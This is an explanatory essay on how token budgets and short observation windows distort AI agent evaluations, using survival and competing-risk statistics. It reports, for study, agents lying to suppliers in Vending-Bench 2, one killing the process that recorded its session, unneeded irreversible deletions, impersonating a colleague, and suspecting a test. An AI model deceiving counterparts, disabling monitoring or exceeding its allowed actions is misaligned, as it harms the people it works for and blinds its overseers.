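AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the human time for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a one-hour task needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That is steeper than the fitted relation unless "thousands" means hundreds of thousands, so it is only a rough guide.

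When every task has the same token limit, agents can make a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, a task estimated to take a human expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This relation concerns the work a task requires. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) separates it from using more tokens on the same task to get a better result. Both raise the cost of an evaluation, but only using more tokens on the same task would show that a model's score depends on an unusually large amount of compute. The fitted relation leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Some of these may have needed more tokens than any run was allowed, in which case the true relation is steeper.

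The token limit has a large effect on time horizon estimates. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best current models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. These are 80% time horizons, not the more common 50% ones.

Both increases are six- or sevenfold, for a 20-fold increase in tokens. If the token limit had been the only obstacle, an exponent of 1 or less would imply at least a 20-fold increase in the time horizon. So either the models had other difficulties with long tasks or the test could not measure the full improvement, and both are plausible. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) lists the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is beyond the range of the data.

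The token limit also changes how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. If the trend were 60% steeper than that, the horizon would double every 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. The direction of the effect makes sense because better models' remaining failures are more concentrated in long tasks, where the limit matters most. Its exact size is less certain because only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and they strongly influence the estimates for the best models.

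The time a task takes a human also imperfectly predicts whether the limit will affect it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of those long tasks in every run, within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth in every run without the limit.

### More budget, more answers and feedback

A larger budget leaves the endpoint unchanged, but allowing another submission changes it from "the first answer is correct" to "at least one answer is correct". If the evaluator also tells the agent when an answer is correct, the agent no longer has to recognise its own success. AISI's tests combined all these changes, and McFadyen and colleagues separated their effects afterwards.

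On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, while allowing repeated submissions added 14.4 points to the first-answer score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the model received no feedback and 25.2 when it was told whether each answer was right. Feedback had a smaller but significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

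Feedback is realistic when the user has a reliable test, as programmers often do. It is much less realistic for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, because someone who could mark every answer would rarely need to ask. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could otherwise solve by trying each option.

The main curves give a run credit for its best answer, so they can never fall. Scoring only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who receives only the last answer would not get the performance the curves show.

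The stopping rule, which ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row, also needs checking. In the tests without feedback, it ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro, so few runs came near the token limit. On Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of runs used up their tokens. A flat curve on the first two benchmarks therefore shows that agents had stopped producing new answers, not that they kept trying for millions more tokens without success.

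One very long run may not be the best use of a large budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents by Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons. After the harness had condensed the conversation a few times, agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again and keeping the best result. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions scored 264 Elo points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

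### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known argument about AI reasoning in June 2025 was partly about whether models had failed or had only run out of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move within 64,000 tokens and without tools. Their accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for several models, and they began to reason less as the puzzles became harder still. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

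*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens, but the answer for 13 takes 82,000 and can't fit. Models sometimes stopped listing moves, saying they wanted "to avoid making this too long". The reply also criticized the test's use of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the grader marked the models wrong for not finding one.

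Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few tests to draw firm statistical conclusions. This test changes the endpoint from carrying out the procedure to describing it. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could follow it for thousands of moves.

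An early draft of the reply overstated how quickly the token limit would matter. The corrected version acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well below the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. Apple's researchers responded with a revised paper that leaves out Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They also reported that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about ten disks. An error at move 40 can't result from a limit that the model would have reached thousands of moves later, so the timing of an error can separate an actual failure from a cut-off run.

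Later replications mostly support the finding that models fail at around eight disks, but not the original result on River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro work through Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so it never had to produce a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached, so token limits were not the main problem there either.

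*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the models' collapse to small random errors that add up over a long answer, as they do in all-or-nothing scores on a 20-step task, rather than to a failure of reasoning. At 99% accuracy per move, a model completes 31 moves (five disks) 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. A constant error rate is too simple to explain Apple's data, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and often got further with ten disks than with twelve.

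Newer models have the same weakness when they have to work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on long chains of reasoning steps. At the greatest depth, one model got 1 of 100 cases right and the other got none, even though every request ran to completion. With tools for writing and running code, accuracy was 88%. The collapse was real, but it shows what models can do in a single unaided answer, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do when it can write a program.

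### False breakthroughs

A short window can also make progress appear at the wrong moment. To find where a model's reasoning "breaks through", researchers sometimes cut the reasoning off at different places, let the model continue from each with a fixed number of tokens, and look for the first place from which it usually succeeds.

Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens of routine work and the test limits each continuation to 1,000 tokens. Continuations from token 1,500 fail because 1,500 tokens of work remain, while those from token 2,000 succeed. The results would suggest a breakthrough at token 2,000, when the only change is that the remaining work now fits within the limit.

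Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for breakthroughs in the reasoning of two small open models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 problem-model combinations. The basic test cut the reasoning off at successive points and let the model continue for 1,024 tokens. It counted a breakthrough if at least three of four continuations succeeded and the success rate stayed that high at the next cut. As a control, the models also started from scratch with the same total number of tokens, since a breakthrough should make the existing reasoning much more useful than a fresh start. Only one of the 178 combinations met the study's criteria for such an advantage. For some of the apparent breakthroughs, the model could solve the problem from just the first 16 tokens of reasoning when it had 4,096 tokens to continue.

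The fresh starts also revealed a difference between the models that a single budget would have hidden. Among the harder problems in the main comparison, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 solved 10–12% at every budget tested. Ministral-3 had needed more tokens, but raising the budget within that range did not help Gemma-4.

In all nine cases with an exactly matched budget, continuing from a long stretch of earlier reasoning worked better than starting again. Mostly, it let the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens. Both models were small and each estimate used only four to eight attempts, so breakthroughs may be more common in larger models, but showing this would require the same control.

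### When a fixed budget is the right question

Speed and cost can justify a short window. A company that needs a fix within 30 minutes has little use for an agent that takes two hours. For that company, the 62% and 42% in the first example are the correct scores, and the fast harness is better.

Long windows can also waste money. If the two harnesses keep working on unsolvable tasks until time runs out, the fast one uses about 30 minutes of agent time per solved task with a 30-minute window and 80 minutes with a four-hour window. The slow one uses about 54 and 100 minutes, respectively, so it costs more per solved task even though the two harnesses have equal scores at four hours.

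In this example, the cost per success rises with every extension because an exponential distribution allows some successes almost immediately, whereas real tasks usually need a minimum amount of work. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult cyber tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose as more of the extra tokens went to runs that could no longer succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants tasks solved as cheaply as possible, but it may be too small to show what the agent can do. Individual runs can still be affordable. AISI's cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost as much as $60, but repeating them over many tasks is expensive.

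AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress, though it says the limit understates what the best models can do. Without it, the models solve so many of the available tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A fixed limit also keeps conditions the same from one model to the next, although the 60% difference in trend shows that the measured rate of progress still depends on the limit chosen. The low limit would be a bad choice for judging risk, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens.

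Comparisons between agents and people can also mislead when the agents get less time. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (June 2026), joelbkr gives the example of PaperBench, on which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. In the original study, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be harder to defend with agents that can use the extra time.

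A fixed budget is therefore legitimate as long as the evaluator states it, but many do not. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the five main benchmarks, including research papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% omitted the token limit, 77% omitted the time limit and 93% omitted the limit on turns.

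## How short windows hide late failures

A short window can miss an unwanted event because its hazard rises late in the run, because an early error takes a long time to have a visible effect, or because the event is rare and the runs contain too few steps. Suppose an evaluator tests three agents in 100 runs of 50 steps each, then deploys them on runs of 1,000 steps. The first can't fail before step 200 and then has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. The second makes a fatal error early in 30% of its runs, but nothing visibly breaks until step 300. The third has a constant hazard of 0.02% per step.

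| Why the window misses it | Failed by step 50 | Failed by step 1,000 | Chance that all 100 short runs look clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rises late | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| Effect is delayed | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Event is rare | 1% | 18% | 37% |

More short runs would help only with the rare event. An evaluator could catch the delayed failure within 50 steps by checking the agent's work instead of waiting for something to break. Finding the late hazard requires longer runs, or runs that start from a late state.

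### The rule of three

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the hazard. If the hazard is h at every step, the probability of n steps without a failure is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of h that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three.

One hundred runs of 50 steps give 5,000 steps, so if none of the runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is about 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per step. Over a 1,000-step run, a hazard of 0.0006 gives a failure probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0006)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 45%. An agent could therefore pass all 100 test runs and still fail in almost half of its 1,000-step runs.

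Even that figure assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard can rise, 50-step runs provide no information about what happens after step 50, no matter how many are run.

To show that fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs fail, an evaluator needs about 300,000 steps without a failure. These could come from 6,000 runs of 50 steps or 300 runs of 1,000 steps. The 300 long runs are much better evidence because they directly test whether the agent gets through 1,000 steps, without assuming a constant hazard. In both cases the bound applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

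### Mistakes that surface late

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An evaluator who stopped after 30 turns might have concluded that the agent was waiting for a slow colleague.

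The same researchers used a language model to find where the failure began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. On the larger of their two datasets, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. The gap is large partly because they defined the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run. It is more telling that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. No human has systematically checked the model's annotations, but 59% of the origins it identified in the larger dataset were within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,794 manually annotated runs of coding agents. Failures typically began within the first few steps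 and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens after an agent makes a mistake. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of its 2,518 runs, which cover software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. The software engineering and computer use runs also have a label for every step.

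| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent makes a mistake but still solves the task | 72% | 19% |

Across all three domains, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Software agents recovered more often because failing tests and error messages exposed their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery figures directional because the samples are smaller. The figures also exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs in which problems built up with no single turning point.

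The annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible step based on an earlier error can count as correct. A short burst of wrong steps is therefore weak evidence that the agent recovered. Based on the step-by-step rates, a burst would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use if only the previous step mattered. But 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that looked fine, because steps that build on an earlier error can be judged correct. An evaluator who reads only the last few steps before the cut-off will usually miss the problem.

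### A model of recovery

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovery matters. At each step a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. It moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

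Here q is the chance of a new error, r the chance of repairing it, and b the chance that it becomes a permanent failure. If K is the table written as a matrix, with c for clean and x for contaminated, the probability that a run has not failed by step N is

S(N) = (Kᴺ)cc + (Kᴺ)cx.

In other words, start clean, apply the table N times, and add the probabilities of the two states that are not failure. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 raises survival at 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The same equation gives the failure rates for shorter windows:

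| Window | Failed, no recovery (r = 0) | Failed, with recovery (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5% | 3% |
| 20 steps | 18% | 8% |
| 50 steps | 57% | 19% |
| 100 steps | 89% | 36% |

An evaluator who runs each agent 100 times with a 10-step window would expect five failures from one and three from the other, and could easily conclude that the agents are equally reliable.

The model also shows how a hazard can rise even when the agent doesn't get worse. A run can fail only from the contaminated state, so the hazard equals b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. For both agents, it is zero at step 1 and 0.0015 at step 2. It then climbs towards 0.03 per step without recovery and 0.0046 with it, as the contaminated share grows.

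Wang and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to data. Real agents may behave differently, and some analyses of task length suggest that their hazard declines. The step labels from the hidden-failures study can't supply r either, because a correct step after a wrong one, which occurred for about 60% of wrong steps in software engineering, doesn't mean that the agent had repaired the error.

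### What recorded runs cannot prove

Some runs are harder than others, and that alone can produce a jump like the one from 3.0% to 40.4%, even if one error doesn't cause the next. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 1% chance of error at each step, one in ten has a 40% chance, and errors within a run are independent. Pooling the runs gives an error rate of 3.5% after a correct step and 33% after a wrong one. The rate is higher after a wrong step only because that step probably came from a hard run.

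Researchers have to intervene to separate these explanations. Wang, Wen and colleagues say the closest thing to an intervention is an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then planted wrong answers in their history and found that later accuracy fell. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a natural experiment that compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task, where a call to an unusual tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. They treat most of the other evidence, including the hidden-failures study, as observational.

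Errors probably cause further errors, but we can't tell from the 40.4% figure how large the effect is. Claims about remedies have the same problem. If an agent ignored a warning at step 20, someone has to rerun the task with the warning enforced to find out whether the agent would have succeeded by heeding it.

### A year behind a vending machine

Business simulations run long enough for late failures to appear. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. These tasks are easy individually, so the difficulty was in repeating them for up to 2,000 messages.

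Every model failed in some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, but sold nothing in one of its five runs. In its shortest run, it thought an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, so a one-month test would have ended long before that point.

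In these averages, the one human participant is listed at 67 days "until sales stop", which is 100% of the run. The human was still selling when observation ended, so the figure is censored and gives only a lower bound. Comparing it with Sonnet's 102 days would wrongly suggest that the human broke down sooner.

The breakdowns of 2025 are a poor guide to the best current models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from the company that built the original, covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deterioration. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances as of late September, rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars:

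| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

A high balance can hide bad conduct. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, understating them by about a fifth. Grok 4.7 lied about a competing quote on day 303. Opus 5.5 also lied on day 6 of another run, so these cases don't show that lying becomes more common over the year. Establishing a trend would require counting the lies per negotiation at each stage.

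Andon Labs also reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. If that claim is based on six solo runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a lie is 39%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a lie. Andon Labs estimates that a run costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 300 runs would cost about $240,000 with Astra or $31,000 with Sol.

Long simulations also give an agent more chances to notice that it is in a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. It recalled details from the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its caution may have been partly a response to the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

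Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses, but with a much shorter window. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few new companies make a profit in 77 hours, and ranking by profit over such a short time favours the agent that spends least. The window is also too short to reveal most of the late problems that *Vending-Bench 2* was designed to detect. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, notes more generally that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made.

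### Safety behaviour in long runs

Agents can also become less safe as a run gets longer. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but after many more messages give an answer that violated its safeguards.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over a long run. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted from its goal to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue earlier patterns of behaviour as the context filled up. The models are now old, so the token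 counts matter less than the method, which tracks the same behaviour throughout the run.

Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their 2,518 runs, including some in runs that had passed. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many happened late in long runs, when the agent deleted files or freed up other resources to keep going. In one case, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the run still counted as solved.

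If the average run lengths in the study hold for the whole collection, the rate is about one unsafe action per 1,200 steps. An evaluator who watched 20 runs of 30 steps would then have about a 60% chance of seeing none. But the count doesn't show that the hazard rises as a run goes on. Showing that would require dividing the unsafe actions at each stage by the number of steps agents took at that stage. Fewer runs reach the late stages, so a modest number of late events could mean a high hazard.

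A clean result is even weaker evidence when the monitor misses failures. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. If a monitor catches only a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). For the 100 runs of 50 steps, a monitor that catches 23% of failures raises the bound from 0.0006 to 0.0026 per step and the possible failure rate over 1,000 steps from 45% to 93%.

### VIGOR: a shorter window for harm

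The VIGOR trial, a notorious case in clinical research, stopped counting a drug's harms before it stopped counting its benefits. The trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, compared the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with the older drug naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib was supposed to be easier on the stomach, and it did roughly halve serious stomach and bowel events. The paper also reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, but the trial had stopped counting heart events about a month before it stopped counting stomach events. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks in between, and counting them would have made the comparison 20 to 4.

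In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern. They argued that leaving out the three cases understated the risk and supported a misleading conclusion that only patients already at high risk of heart disease were in danger. The researchers replied that the analysis had correctly excluded the cases because they occurred after a cut-off date chosen in advance. The editors stood by their criticism in 2006 and said that the unequal dates had inevitably skewed the results. Fixing a date in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the results, but it doesn't make a shorter window for harm fair.

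A second dispute concerned when the risk began. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 after a longer trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. The APPROVe paper reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would have reassured people who took the drug briefly. The paper had to be corrected in 2006 because the statistical test it described did not show a significant change in relative risk over time. The trial had too few events in the early months to reliably distinguish a risk that began late from one present from the start.

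An evaluator can easily repeat VIGOR's mistake by ending each agent run as soon as the task's tests pass. They see the whole benefit but may miss a background process that fills the disk an hour later. Harms need at least as long an observation window as benefits, and often a longer one.

### When a shortcut can replace long exposure

To estimate a late hazard, an evaluator can save the state of some long runs and start many short continuations from each saved state. Suppose ten runs reach step 900 and the evaluator continues each one ten times for 50 steps. This takes 14,000 steps, compared with 95,000 for 100 separate runs to step 950. If none of the continuations fails and all are independent, the hazard between steps 900 and 950 is below 0.0006 per step.

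The continuations probably won't be independent, though, because each group of ten shares a history. In the worst case, continuations from the same state always have the same outcome, so there are effectively only ten observations. The upper bound on the chance of failing within those 50 steps is then 26% instead of 3%. Saving more states is therefore usually better than running more continuations from each.

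The saved state has to include everything that could affect the agent's behaviour, such as the full conversation, its notes, its files and the condition of any outside service. A short summary might leave out an error that would have caused trouble later. The state should also come from the agent under test, since another model's history would contain different mistakes.

Evaluators can often study delayed effects faster by planting errors than by waiting for natural ones, which take 33 steps on average to appear at q = 0.03. They randomly choose which runs receive a false belief or a damaged file, then measure how often the agent repairs it. This lets them estimate r and b in the recovery model. Random assignment also keeps them from mistaking the effect of a hard run for the effect of an error. The main weakness is that a planted error may be easier to notice than one the agent made itself.

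Stress tests make failures more frequent by putting the agent under pressure. Engineers similarly run a component hot to make it wear out faster, but they often have a formula for how temperature affects its life. Nobody has a comparable formula for agents, so we can use stress tests to find failures but not to estimate how often they will happen in normal use.

A stress test also has to match the cause of the failure. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so filling the context would have been a poor test for the vending-machine failures. Filling it would make more sense for the destructive deletions in the hidden-failures study, especially with a nearly full disk. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks step by step and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate. A stress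 test that only makes individual steps harder could easily miss both kinds of error.

These shortcuts are least reliable when nobody knows what the late failure will look like, which is often the case with a new model. Some full-length runs are then worth doing, and evaluators can also use them to check the shortcuts. If continuations from saved states predict that 5% of runs will fail between steps 900 and 1,000, but 8 of 20 full-length runs do, the saved states are missing something important.

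## When a run can end in several ways: competing risks

Longer runs give late failures time to appear, but they also have more chances to end for another reason. An agent that finishes at step 400 can't delete a file at step 600, so an evaluator who counts deletions has to decide how to treat that run. Medical statisticians would call the finish a competing risk. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, death from any other cause is a competing risk (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016, *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*).

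Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow test avoided competing risks because only one event could end a run early. When agents do ordinary work, a run can end in at least eight ways, and the evaluator has to classify each one.

| How the run ends | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | The event itself if the endpoint is success, a competing event if it is a violation |
| Wrong answer | Competing event |
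| Giving up partway | Competing event |
| Refusing the task | Competing event |
| Full context window | Competing event |
| Time limit | Censoring, if the evaluator fixed the limit in advance |
| Human interruption | Censoring if the person had scheduled it, a competing event if the person reacted to the agent |
| Infrastructure fault | Censoring if unrelated to the run, a competing event if the agent caused it |

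An ending counts as censoring if the evaluation causes it and the stopped runs would otherwise have continued like the runs still under way. Endings that would also happen in real use are normally competing events. A full context window belongs in this group because it is a limit of the model and harness that users would also run into.

If every run has the same limit, counting a timeout as censoring or as failure makes no difference to the share solved by that limit. The choice matters when limits differ between tasks, or when estimating what would happen after the limit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. The true number may be lower, because Bouke counted the distinction as absent if a publication did not mention it.

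The label for how a run ended can also be misleading. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that GPT-5.4 tended to give up on difficult tasks, more so with the Terminus-2 harness than with Codex, so giving up depends partly on the harness. They also found four GAIA2 benchmark tasks in which the simulation never produced the events the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.

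### Cumulative incidence

With several possible endings, each has its own hazard. The cause-specific hazard hₖ(t) is the rate at which ending k happens at time t among runs that are still going. The sum of these hazards determines S(t), which now means the probability that a run has not ended in any way by time t:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ Σₖ hₖ(u) du).

The cumulative incidence Fₖ(t) is the probability that a run has ended in way k by time t:

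Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du.

A run ends in a violation at time u only if it lasts until u and then breaks a rule. The integral adds up the probability of this over every moment up to t. Anything that ends runs early lowers S(u), which lowers the incidence of violations even if their hazard stays the same.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978, replaces the integral with a sum. At each time tⱼ when a run ends, let nⱼ be the number of runs under observation just before, and dₖⱼ the number that end in way k. Then

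Fₖ(tⱼ) = Fₖ(tⱼ₋₁) + S(tⱼ₋₁) × dₖⱼ/nⱼ.

S comes from the Kaplan–Meier formula with every kind of ending counted as an event.

Suppose an evaluator watches 100 runs over three blocks of 100 steps each, and the harness stops a run at its first violation. In each block, all the violations happen before any run finishes normally.

| Block | Runs at start | Violations | Normal finishes | Violation hazard | Added to incidence |
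|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 100% × 10% = 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20% × 50% = 10% |

The cumulative incidence of violations is 30%, which matches the 30 violations in 100 runs. If an evaluator treats normal finishes as censored and applies Kaplan–Meier, the estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, which implies a 64% chance of a violation. The same method gives a 100% chance of a normal finish, so the two probabilities add up to 164%. One minus Kaplan–Meier is biased upward as an estimate of incidence, and *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* recommends the cumulative incidence function instead.

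*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that analysts have read figures like the 64% as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. Here, that would be a world in which the agent never finishes and always works for all 300 steps. A company that gives its agent new work as soon as it finishes might want to know this probability. But 64% is correct only if the runs that finished early would have been as risky as the ones that went on, and the longer runs were probably on harder tasks. The recorded runs can't show whether the risks would have been equal, but the evaluator could test this by giving agents that finish early another task.

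When every run reaches its end, simple counting gives the same 30%, so the Aalen–Johansen estimator is needed only if some runs are censored. Suppose planned maintenance stops 10 of the 50 runs that remain after the first block. The other 40 continue in the same proportions as before, with 8 violations and 16 finishes in the second block, then 8 violations and 8 finishes in the third. Counting all 100 runs now gives 26 violations, or 26%, and dropping the 10 interrupted runs gives 26 in 90, or 29%. The estimator gives 10% + 50% × 8/40 + 20% × 8/16, which is still 30%.

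Cumulative incidence still depends on the window. In Bouke's example with constant hazards, one agent has a 1% chance of a violation and a 1% chance of finishing at each attempt, while another has a 10% chance of each. Both eventually end half their runs in a violation, but after ten attempts the incidence is 9% for the first agent and 45% for the second.

### An agent that quits looks safer

Consider a second agent with the same hazards of violating and of finishing as the agent above, but which sometimes gives up.

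| Block | Runs at start | Violations | Normal finishes | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 51 | 32 |

The second agent's incidence of violations is 17%, against 30% for the first. In every block, though, the two agents are equally likely to break a rule if they are still working. The second agent looks safer because it often stops before the later, riskier blocks.

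Whether the agent is safer for its owner depends on what happens after it gives up. If the owner abandons the task, there are fewer violations. If the owner restarts the task from the beginning each time the agent gives up, until it finishes or breaks a rule, the chance of a violation is 17/(17 + 51), or 25%, assuming the agent gives up at random. If the owner tells the agent to carry on from where it stopped, and the hazards don't change, the chance returns to 30%.

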